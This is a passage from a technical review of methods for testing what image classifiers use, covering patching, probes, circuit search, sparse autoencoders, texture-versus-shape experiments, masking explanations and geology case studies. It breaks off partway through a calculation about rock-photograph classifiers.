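Before patching became common, researchers often relied on linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some quantity, such as the number of objects in the picture, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. Huang and Chang (2025) tested whether it also shows that the network uses the information in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*.

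Their network was a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention passes information between tokens. The network also has an extra token, the class token, that doesn't represent any patch. After the last layer, the network uses this token to classify the picture.

Huang and Chang trained a standard 12-layer model to count from one to ten black shapes in an image. The shapes were squares that filled exactly one patch and rectangles that filled exactly three. Every patch was therefore either full or empty, and the researchers knew which tokens belonged to which object. They made 100 images for each count and held back a quarter for testing. The model counted perfectly on both the training and test images.

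The main example uses two images, the first with a square and a rectangle and the second with only the square. The measured output is the score for "2" minus the score for "1". In the early layers, copying the rectangle's tokens into the second image changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying the empty patches into the first changed it from 2 to 1. This is unsurprising, since these swaps effectively add or erase the rectangle. In later layers, the same swaps no longer changed the answer.

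In the middle layers, copying the square's token from either image to the other changed the answer to match the image the token came from, even though the square is identical in both. By this depth, the square's token contains information about the rest of the image. In the final layers, only copying the class token changed the answer.

Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens, and the results did not line up with those from patching:

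| Token | Layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Class token | Middle | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| Class token | Final | Yes | Yes |

The object tokens in the final layers are the clearest case of information that can be read from the network but that the network does not use. This is partly because the answer comes from the class token, and few or no layers remain in which the object tokens could influence that token.

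The result for the class token in the middle layers is more puzzling, because this token already contains a good estimate of the count and will eventually determine the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information to it from the other tokens, which would override whatever the researchers copied in. They call this explanation preliminary. Blocking attention from the object tokens to the class token at these depths would test it more directly.

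The opposite mismatch, where object tokens affect the answer but a probe can barely read the count from them, should be interpreted more cautiously. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and each probe used only one object token at a time, so the count might be spread over several. Further tests suggest that each token carries only part of the count. In one, Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's tokens from an image with four objects into an image with only the rectangle. This raised the answer from 1 to 2 in layers 6 to 8, counting from zero, and had no effect in layers 9 to 11. Adding one square's token raised the answer to 3 in layers 6 and 7, but adding any two squares' tokens never raised it to 4.

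The general pattern held across 20 pairs of images, all of drawn shapes and all tested in one trained network. This shows that a probe's success in detecting a feature does not establish that the network uses it. How often probes detect unused features in classifiers of photographs remains unknown.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, found related evidence using more realistic pictures, composite photographs such as birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They treated the background as the cue and made matched images without it. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the matched image and measured how much of the cue's effect on the class score disappeared. In a convolutional network and a vision transformer, the replacement stopped working at some layer and did not work at any later one in 86–93% of cases, typically 57–66% of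 the way through the layers. In most cases, the difference between the two runs had already begun to spread beyond the cue's location. A researcher who replaced activations only at that location in a late layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the network did not use the background.

### Searching for whole circuits

Patching one place at a time does not show how information travels between places. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched two vision transformers for the connections that matter to a class. One was ViT-B, a standard ImageNet classifier. The other was OpenCLIP, which is trained to match images with captions and can classify a picture by comparing it with the class names.

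Each layer of a vision transformer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, and later components read from that total. The input to component v is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier components u, and a researcher can replace any one of them:

input to v = Σ_u [k_uv · r_u(x) + (1 − k_uv) · r_u(x̃)]

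Here x is the original image, x̃ is a copy with the object cut out and the gap filled in, and r_u is the output of component u. If k_uv is 1, the connection between u and v carries its normal signal, and if it is 0, the connection carries the signal from the image without the object. The search sets each k_uv to 0 in turn and leaves it there if the class score hardly changes. The connections whose k_uv is still 1 at the end form the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues used 128 correctly classified images per class.

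On ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept nearly all the accuracy on the target class. The best competing method, adapted from work on language models, needed about ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy. Circuits for related classes also overlapped more than those for unrelated classes. For example, the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared far more connections with each other than with the circuit for revolvers.

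These circuits are small partly because the filled-in image keeps its original background. Connections that carry only background information therefore transmit the same signal for both images, and the search can discard them without affecting the output. Żukowska and colleagues intended this, since they wanted circuits for objects. But a compact zebra circuit is no evidence that the classifier ignores grassland, because the discarded connections still supply information about it.

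A stronger test is whether the circuit gives control over behaviour. OpenCLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a written word such as "church" on a picture of something else leads the model to answer "church". Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for 13 words that worked well as attacks. For each component in the circuit, they computed the average difference v between its activations with and without the text. They then partly removed this direction from the component's output h:

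h′ = h − α · max(0, c) · v

where c measures how much of v is present in h, and α sets the strength of the edit. This is called steering.

Steering reduced the attacks' success rate from 39.1% to 2.8% with large text, and from 39.4% to 1.6% with many small pieces of text. These reductions are less informative than they look, because the researchers report the results at a steering strength chosen to cut the success rate by 90%. The small loss of accuracy on pictures without text is more informative. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 55.8% in the first case and from 57.1% to 55.7% in the second, though for text around the border it fell to 49.9%. Steering the same number of connections outside the circuit did not reduce the attacks' success until it had greatly reduced the model's accuracy, which is good evidence that the circuit carries the effect of the text.

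The same control gave less favourable results in another test, in which OpenCLIP had to match pictures with captions, some of which contained an inserted word for a weapon. The model wrongly preferred those captions 11.7% of the time. Steering with circuits for rifles and revolvers reduced this to about 5%, but steering random connections also reduced it, to about 9%, so roughly two fifths of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

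The search also finds different circuits when it uses different samples of images. For each class, Żukowska and colleagues ran it 20 times, with a new set of 128 images each time. Two circuits typically shared 60–80% of the connections that appeared in at least one of them. Using more images made the circuits more consistent, and connections from attention heads varied most. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to real redundancy in the network, where several overlapping circuits can do the same job.

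### Circuits with a guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, set out to make the result of such a search provably stable. Their method works with any search procedure. It takes the images that represent a class, deletes each with probability p, runs the search on those left, and repeats this many times. A channel enters the certified circuit only if the search selects it in more than a fraction τ of the runs. The method excludes channels whose selection varies too much. The certified channels are then guaranteed to stay the same under up to

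r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

changes to the set of images, where a change adds, removes or swaps one image and the brackets mean rounding down.

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used 50 images per class, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, so r = 1. With 99.9% confidence, changing any one of the 50 images would not change the certified channels. This guarantee is modest because it does not cover larger changes, such as replacing five photographs of crocodiles on land with five of crocodiles in water. In practice, though, the certified circuits also tended to be more stable when the researchers repeated the search on quite different pictures.

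The accuracy figures are more striking, but they should be interpreted with care. On ImageNet, the full ResNet-101 network classified 78% of the test images correctly, while the certified circuits, with about a third of the channels, classified 95% correctly. On a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the network classified 7% correctly and the circuits 94%.

An explanation of a network should reproduce its mistakes as well as its successes, so a circuit that is right where the network is nearly always wrong does not explain the network faithfully. The researchers' test also makes high accuracy easier to reach. They set all channels outside the crocodile circuit to zero, which removes much of the evidence for other classes, and then tested the circuit only on pictures of crocodiles. A circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%. To show that the circuit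 recognises crocodiles, they would also need to test it on pictures of other things.

Anani and colleagues also examined the channels the method had rejected. For digital watches, the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the unstable ones responded to hands and wrists. This is encouraging, but a channel counts as stable if the search keeps choosing it, whether or not it represents part of the object, so the wrist channels would probably be certified too if nearly every photograph of a watch showed a wrist.

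### Editing one feature at a time

Circuits of this kind consist of whole components or channels, which may each represent several things. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to edit a single feature instead. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied them to vision transformers. An autoencoder's reconstruction of a layer is never perfect, and simply substituting it would change the output for reasons unrelated to the feature. Stevens and colleagues therefore record the reconstruction error, change one feature's activity from f_i to f_i′, reconstruct the layer, and add the error back. Everything else cancels, which leaves

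x′ = x + (f_i′ − f_i) · d_i

so the edit moves the activations along the feature's own direction d_i and nowhere else.

In their main example, a classifier of bird species correctly identified a blue jay. The researchers selected the patches on its wing and found a feature, one of 24,576, that was also active on blue feathers in other pictures. When they suppressed it, the answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In a second example, they suppressed a feature for sand in a model that labels each region of a picture. The labels for the sandy regions changed to "earth, ground" and "water", and the labels elsewhere did not change meaningfully.

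These results are evidence that the network uses the features, and its new answers are the ones we would expect if the labels were right. But the researchers found the features by hand and present examples, not success rates. The result of the bird edit would also make sense if the feature represented blue jays in general and the nutcracker was the class with the next-highest score. Suppressing the feature in pictures of other blue birds would help to decide between the two explanations. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more controlled design for an aircraft classifier. It compares suppressing the chosen feature with suppressing a random one, and with passing the activations through the autoencoder without suppressing anything.

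Labelling a feature correctly is a separate problem, especially in vision transformers. Because attention mixes information across the image, the patch where a feature is active may not contain what activated it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced features back to the patches that drove them. One feature seemed to detect open mouths but turned out to need eyes and a nose as well, so "roaring face" was a better description. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, instead raise or lower one feature and convert the edited activations back into an image, so that the visible difference shows what the feature stands for. However, the decoder used for this conversion might add details that usually accompany the feature.

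### What an intervention leaves open

Accuracy may drop after an ablation because the network lost what the component computed, or only because the ablation disturbed the network at a sensitive point. Kousar and Zia (2026) separated these two explanations in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks. Kousar and Zia replaced a block's output with its average, which changes each channel by some amount. They then shuffled these changes across channels, so that the disturbance had the same size and location but no longer matched what the block had computed.

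Across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, removing a block from the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the average difference between real and shuffled removals was probably below 0.05 points. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, real removals lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones. An ablation score can therefore mean quite different things in different networks, and few of the experiments described above include such a control.

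The value that replaces the activation also matters. Suppose a unit's activation averages 5 but is 6 on a certain image, and the class score rises by 2 for each increase of 1 in the activation. Setting the activation to zero lowers the score by 12, but setting it to its average lowers the score by only 2. The average removes only what is particular to this image, whereas zero also removes a constant contribution that later layers may rely on for every image. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that circuits in a language model had to be larger to perform well when the rest of the network was set to zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that does the least damage, on the grounds that any further damage comes from the replacement and not from the missing information. There is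 no standard choice, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding circuits, notes that the choice can change which search method looks best.

Even values taken from real images can combine into a state that no real image produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that two units' activations, u₁ and u₂, always lie within a circle of radius 1. One image gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying u₁ from the first image into the second produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle. A later unit that computes max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 1.5) can't be activated by any real image, because u₁ + u₂ never exceeds about 1.41 inside the circle, but its activation at (1, 1) is 0.5. If that unit feeds into the class score, the researcher will credit u₁ with an effect that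 it never has in normal use.

Grant and colleagues showed that several common methods, including reconstruction with sparse autoencoders, push activations outside their usual range. This is often harmless, because the difference may not affect later layers. In harmful cases, the edit can activate a dormant pathway and produce the behaviour the researcher predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about how common such false confirmations are.

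Backup pathways cause the opposite error by making an important component appear unimportant. When Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type from a MambaVision model at once, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing each block separately, because the remaining blocks had compensated for each single removal. Similar effects are well documented in language models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that later neurons partly compensate for a missing attention head. If InceptionV1 had still recognised right-facing animals without its detector, that would not have shown that the detector was unused, since the more direct connections in the same circuit might have compensated for its loss.

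Finding a circuit does not explain it. The zebra circuit in a vision transformer is a list of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, and each connection carries hundreds of numbers per patch. The list does not show whether the network is detecting stripes, the outline of a horse or both. Żukowska and colleagues suggest examining the neurons within each connection as a next step.

*From Approximation to Emergence* requires several results together as strong evidence for a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effects carry over to new examples. Circuits found by search have most of these results but lack the simpler replacement, because building one requires knowing what the circuit computes. The hand-set versions of InceptionV1's curve detectors come closest to such a replacement.

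## Evidence from edited images: texture, shape and masked regions

A researcher can also test whether a classifier relies on a zebra's stripes without altering the network, by changing the stripes in the picture and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. Such tests don't require access to the weights. They can show what the network as a whole detects and uses, but not how it computes its answer. Since 2018, researchers have run several rounds of these experiments to test the claim that image classifiers recognise objects more by texture than by shape.

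### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared two accounts of how convolutional classifiers recognise objects. The classifiers might assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, or they might rely mostly on texture. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, such as skin or many bottles side by side. They define shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline.

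Researchers first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and line drawings. Networks recognised these much less often than people did. But networks tend to do badly on any picture very different from their training photographs, so the missing texture might not have been the reason.

The main experiment therefore used cue-conflict images, which contain both cues but make them disagree. A method called style transfer adjusts the pixels of an image until a trained network's activations match two targets. One is a photograph of an object, which the activations must match position by position. The other is a photograph of a texture, for which only these sums must match:

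G_ij = Σ_p a_i(p) · a_j(p)

Here a_i(p) is the activation of unit i at position p. The sums depend on which units are active together but not on where, so they capture the texture of elephant skin without the elephant's outline. Combining them with a photograph of a cat produces an image of a cat with an elephant's skin.

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such images from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories, using only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The instructions favoured neither cue and said that there was no right answer. The measure was

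shape share = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape and n_texture count the answers that matched each cue. Answers that matched neither were left out.

The shape share was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave the cat with elephant skin a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant and almost none of being a cat. InceptionV1 has the well-studied curve detectors, so a network can detect curves reliably and still usually give the answer that matches the texture.

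To investigate where this preference comes from, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A new ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape share of 81%. They also tested a version of ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its top five answers included the right class 70% of the time when it was trained on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% of the time when it was trained and tested on the repainted images. Ordinary ImageNet evidently contains enough local cues for a network to do fairly well without seeing whole shapes. The preference therefore seems to come more from the training data than from convolution itself.

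Cue-conflict images look unnatural, and style transfer can distort the object. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, avoided both problems by rendering three-dimensional models of objects such as teapots, hammers and lemons. They covered the models with seven animal skins, for 56 combinations, and rendered each in many poses for a ResNet-18 to classify. Among images that the network had classified correctly with the original surface, each skin reduced accuracy by 90–95%.

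Restricting the test to those images mattered because the network recognised the plain mug only 13% of the time, even in an easy pose on a white background. Accuracy may have dropped simply because zebra-striped lemons are confusing, so the wrong answers are more informative. These matched the skin more often than the object. A pitcher was one exception, and the network most often called it a vase. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that the vases in the training photographs vary so much in texture that the network had to learn their shape. However, a new skin changes an object's colour as well as its texture, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

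### How much of the picture each cue covers

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the object's contours occupy only part of it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) tested whether this imbalance had produced the result. They kept the same kind of network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and changed only the test images.

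The network's shape share was 21.4% on the original cue-conflict images and rose to 66.3% when the researchers painted the background white. They then shrank the objects, reasoning that halving an object's width and height leaves a quarter of its textured area but half the length of its contours. The shape share rose further, to 87.7% at half size and 89.1% at quarter size.

A white background weakens texture, but it also strengthens shape by making the outline stand out. With a landscape photograph as the background, the shape share was 55.2%, still more than double the original figure. The shape share, including in the 2018 figures, therefore depends on the test images as well as the network.

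The shape share can rise even when the network gives the shape answer less often, because it counts only answers that match one of the two cues. When the objects were shrunk from half size to quarter size, the shape share rose slightly, but the proportion of answers that matched either cue fell from 57.1% to 42.7%. The network therefore gave the shape answer on about 50% of all images at half size and 38% at quarter size.

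Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks on drawn images, each containing two features chosen from a set of colours, shapes and textures. They tested which feature the networks followed when two conflicted. The networks tended to follow whichever covered more pixels. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. Making a feature more variable, or leaving it out of some training images, weakened the preference for it. The networks had no general preference for texture once the researchers controlled for size.

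### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the 2018 test did not cleanly separate texture from shape. The transferred texture also carries colour and pieces of contour, so an answer that matches the "texture" may be based on small shapes. They also note that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

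Their more general objection is to forcing a choice. A network might follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues but rely mainly on the other in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time, without adding a competing one, and measured how much accuracy remained:

- For global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- For local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as eyes and wheels.
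- For texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. Twenty people took part, this time choosing from written category names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unedited photographs.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
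|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Suppressing local shape hurt every network's performance by far the most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the 2018 result may have reflected this reliance. Modern training more than doubled the performance ResNet-50 retained without local shape, so the weakness is not inherent to the architecture.

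However, the shape edit was stronger than the texture edit. By the researchers' measures, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape signal, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture signal. A stronger texture filter would presumably have reduced performance more, though it would also have removed more of the shape. The table is therefore good evidence that networks need local structure, but weaker evidence that they need it more than texture.

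The 800 photographs were also easy to classify, mostly chosen because a ResNet-50 was very confident about them. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy when texture was suppressed and 24% when local shape was suppressed. It relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the classes. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall, most of which have a distinctive surface.

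### What remains of the texture claim

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the cues in the 2018 images. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People may therefore have preferred shape partly because they could not recognise the textures.

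Kim and colleagues also criticise the scoring, which gives a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures the same shape share as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The 2018 test also converted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 16 categories, and later evaluations often allow only a small set of answers. A network whose first choice is "rabbit" then gets credit for "cat" if "cat" is its highest-ranked permitted answer. When Kim and colleagues counted only a network's first choice among all classes, convolutional networks identified on average 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the cue-conflict images. Most of these images were apparently too distorted to reveal much about how networks classify ordinary photographs.

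Their replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, uses 6,000 images that isolate either shape or texture, drawn from ten classes that people recognise by shape and ten that they recognise by texture. It scores each cue separately by averaging 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct class among all the network's answers. Convolutional networks ranked the correct class first for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. These figures don't show which cue matters more, because the shape classes (such as hourglass) and the texture classes (such as strawberry) may not be equally hard.

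Texture alone is enough for some classes. Hoak and McDaniel (2024), in *Explorations in Texture Learning*, gave a ResNet-50 5,640 photographs of textures in 47 groups. It classified 73% of the honeycombed textures as honeycomb, although many were of other things, such as bathroom tiles. It classified about a quarter of the dotted textures as bibs, and the researchers then found bibs with polka dots in ImageNet. Those bibs plausibly explain this unexpected association, though the researchers did not retrain the network without them. Some expected associations were missing. For example, scaly textures were not associated with fish or reptiles, and their most common label was honeycomb, at 13.5%. In 41 of the 47 groups, every class received less than 30% of the predictions.

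The best-supported part of the original claim is that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on local detail and less on the overall arrangement of an object. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy on images cut into nine pieces and shuffled. Texture is part of that local detail, and most of it for some classes. The evidence no longer supports the claim that classifiers generally rely more on texture than on shape, or that convolutional networks are inherently biased this way.

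The balance also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs were more sensitive to the loss of texture, while networks trained on medical images were more sensitive to the loss of colour. Relying on texture may be appropriate in such fields, and in geology, where texture helps to identify many rocks.

### Finding a small set of pixels that keeps the answer

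Experiments on texture and shape start with a named cue and average the results over many images, whereas masking methods search a single image for the regions that matter to its classification.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a minimal sufficient set of pixels. A set is sufficient if the classifier still gives its original answer when a fixed masking value replaces all the other pixels, and minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. A set is contrastive if masking it and leaving the rest of the image visible changes the answer. *Causal Identification of Sufficient, Contrastive and Complete Feature Sets in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) adds complete sets, which produce exactly the same confidence as the full image.

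Testing every set of pixels would take far too long, so Chockler and colleagues' program, ReX, approximates the answer. To see how, suppose an image is a four-by-four grid of cells with quadrants A, B, C and D. A, B and C each have one cell that shows part of a starfish, and every other cell shows sand. The classifier labels the image "starfish" whenever at least two of the three starfish cells are visible.

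1. ReX masks the quadrants in every combination. Apart from the full image, there are 14 ways to leave at least one quadrant visible. The answer is still "starfish" in seven of them.
2. It gives each quadrant a responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other quadrants it must mask before masking this one changes the answer. Masking A alone changes nothing, because B and C are still visible. Once B is masked, masking A does change the answer, so k = 1 and A has a responsibility of 1/2. The same is true of B and C. Masking D never matters, so its responsibility is 0.
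3. It takes a smallest combination that kept the answer, such as A and B, and divides each quadrant further. While it tests the four cells of A, it keeps B visible and C and D masked. Only the starfish cell in A matters, so that cell gets a responsibility of 1. It then does the same for B.
4. It starts again with different random divisions, 20 times by default, and averages the results. Some rounds will choose C instead of A or B, so all three starfish cells end up with high scores.
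5. It begins with a fully masked image and reveals the cells in order of their scores until the answer is "starfish" again. It stops after two cells, an eighth of the image.

In a real image, the divisions continue until a piece has fewer than ten pixels or all four pieces have the same responsibility. The final set is always sufficient, but it may contain a few unnecessary pixels.

The two cells in this example are also contrastive, since masking them leaves only one starfish cell. If the classifier had needed just one of the three, a single cell would have been sufficient, but masking it would not have changed the classification. Chockler and colleagues found something similar in a real photograph of a starfish, which had four separate sufficient sets. In an image of a partly hidden bus, the rear tyre was sufficient on its own, while the front tyre was sufficient only with a small piece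 of the rear one. Highlighting only one region can therefore mislead readers about what the classifier needs.

The sufficient sets covered on average 3–4% of the image for ResNet-50 and 14–22% for a vision transformer, depending on the collection of photographs. On a collection with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, on average 64% of a ResNet-50 set was inside the outline and the rest was background. When Chockler and colleagues placed black patches on photographs without changing the classifier's answer, on average 97% of the set was outside the patch. This is reassuring because a patch that leaves the answer unchanged should not be part of the explanation.

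These sets show where the evidence is but not which of its properties the classifier uses. A piece of tyre has a curved edge, a dark colour and a tread pattern, and the classifier might use any of these. A further experiment could keep the tyre visible and change only its tread or colour.

### Removing whole objects

*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) removes nameable items from photographs. A language model that can process images lists the items, such as a beak or feathers. A second model finds the pixels that belong to each item, and a third, called an inpainting model, fills the area with plausible background. OCCAM measures an item's effect as the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence in its original answer.

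On a large collection of labelled photographs, removing an item from an image reduced a ResNet-50's confidence by 47% on average, and removing the most important item in each image reduced it by 94%. For items chosen by an earlier method, the reductions were 44% and 84%. Russo and colleagues also removed up to three influential items from each image given to models that match images with captions. The accuracy of one version of CLIP fell from 69% to 23% with one item removed, 11% with two and 7% with three. The accuracy of SigLIP, a similar model, fell from 78% to 29%, 17% and 14%.

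These drops are large partly because the items can be large. The comparison on labelled photographs excluded only areas that covered at least 99% of the image. An item may also be the object itself. In the example of a macaw, removing areas labelled "macaw" or "parrot" had a very large effect, while removing the beak or an eye had little. The large effect is hardly surprising, since it shows only that the classifier needs to see the bird, not whether it relied on the bird's colours, feathers or outline. The small effect of the beak is more informative, although the beak might matter more if other parts of the bird were hidden. Removing random areas of the same size would help to separate the importance of an item from the effect of removing that much of the image.

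### When the edit itself changes the answer

Masking an area removes information, but it also adds straight edges and a uniform colour if the mask is a grey or black rectangle, and the classifier may respond to these. If the mask follows an object's outline, the hole still shows the object's shape. A classifier might also treat a white mask as evidence of snow. In the extreme case, a classifier could give the original answer to a completely masked image, and the explanation would then contain no pixels by Chockler and colleagues' definition.

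Shuffling an image in an 8 × 8 grid creates visible lines between the pieces. Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of these lines by copying only them onto the unshuffled image. On a scale where 1 is normal accuracy, the lines alone reduced a ResNet-50 with basic training to 0.54, and full shuffling reduced it to 0.07. For ConvNeXtV2, the figures were 0.91 and 0.35. Full shuffling did more damage than the lines in both networks, but the lines alone accounted for about half of the ResNet-50's loss. The same edit can therefore have very different side effects in two networks, which makes it risky to compare networks this way.

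Inpainting avoids obvious holes, but the new background is a guess. Inpainting might leave traces that a person would miss, or add something that acts as a cue. Russo and colleagues checked for such problems with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. The distance was 0.76 for one collection and 1.20 for the other, which they consider negligible. However, it describes whole collections, so it could be low even if a few edits went badly wrong. Generating an entirely new version of the image carries similar risks.

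Composite images like those of Wang and Lu are safer to edit because the object and the background are separate layers. Wang and Lu still discarded image pairs in which the edit had failed, altered other content or left obvious traces. Ordinary photographs have no such layers, but a researcher can at least repeat the test with several masking values and keep only the results that hold for all of them.

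## Case studies from geology: rocks, soils and places

Editing a photograph can show that a classifier depends on a texture, but not why the texture goes with the class. Geology can often explain why, because wind, ice, heat and running water leave marks on rock, and geologists had worked out many of these processes long before anyone trained a network on the results. Researchers can therefore begin a case study with a mark whose origin is largely settled and test whether the network has found it.

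Many of these classifiers classify photographs of thin sections, slices of rock about 0.03 millimetres thick that a geologist mounts on glass and photographs through a microscope with polarising filters. With one filter (plane-polarised light), the image shows the minerals' outlines and natural colours. With a second filter at right angles to the first (cross-polarised light), many minerals show bright colours or go dark, depending on their structure and orientation.

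### Six rocks and two scale bars

Zheng and colleagues chose six sedimentary rocks that a geologist can easily tell apart. Quartz arenite, feldspathic arenite and lithic arenite are sandstones, distinguished by quartz, feldspar and fragments of older rock respectively. Siltstone has much finer grains, oolitic packstone has ooids, and dolomite has colourful, well-formed crystals. The researchers took 1,356 cross-polarised photographs of 15 samples, used about 60% of them for training and divided the rest between validation and testing. They trained three standard convolutional networks, ResNet-50, MobileNet-V3 and EfficientNet-B2.

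The paper gives two sets of test accuracies. ResNet-50's accuracy, for example, is 0.947 in the text and 0.910 in the results table. The table is more credible because its accuracies, unlike those in the text, correspond to whole numbers of photographs in a test set of 268. If the table is right, ResNet-50 classified 244 photographs correctly, MobileNet-V3 242 and EfficientNet-B2 241.

To see which parts of the photographs mattered, Zheng and colleagues made saliency maps with Grad-CAM. This method starts from the network's last convolutional layer, where each channel k has an activation M_k(i, j) at every position of an N × N grid. It first computes how much the score y of the chosen class would rise with a small increase in the channel's activation, averaged over all positions:

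w_k = (1/N²) Σ_ij ∂y/∂M_k(i, j)

It then adds up the channels at each position, weighted by these averages, and sets negative totals to zero:

map(i, j) = ReLU(Σ_k w_k · M_k(i, j))

Suppose one channel responds to round grains and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to straight bars and has a weight of 2 (these numbers are invented). If the first channel has an activation of 4 on an ooid and the second has an activation of 1.5 on the scale bar, the map's value is 2 at the ooid and 3 at the bar, so the bar looks more important.

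The map is coarse because the last grid of a ResNet-50 with the usual input size is only 7 × 7. It also covers the score of only one class. If a scale bar raises the scores for oolitic packstone and feldspathic arenite equally, it will appear in the maps for both rocks without affecting which one scores higher.

In the published examples, the maps for the three networks often highlighted scale bars, the cement between grains, cracks, or just a few of the grains. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the networks classified the rocks by irrelevant features. The researchers had deliberately photographed the rocks with different scale bars, and quartz arenite was the only rock with cracks, so scale bars and cracks were both correlated with rock class.

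### Could scale bars and cracks produce this accuracy?

Scale bars and cracks can explain only part of ResNet-50's score of 0.91. Feldspathic arenite and oolitic packstone share one type of scale bar, and the other four rocks share the other. A classifier that sees only the type of bar can do no better than name one rock for each type, which gets 2/6 of the photographs right if the classes are of equal size. Cracks separate quartz arenite from the three other rocks with the same type of bar, which raises the limit to 3/6, but only if every photograph of quartz arenite shows a crack.

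The classes were not equal in size, however. Zheng and colleagues deliberately included more photographs of quartz arenite, feldspathic arenite, lithic arenite and dolomite, which they considered harder to identify. If p is each rock's share of the photographs, the limit becomes

p(quartz arenite) + max[p(lithic arenite), p(siltstone), p(dolomite)] + max[p(feldspathic arenite), p(oolitic packstone)]

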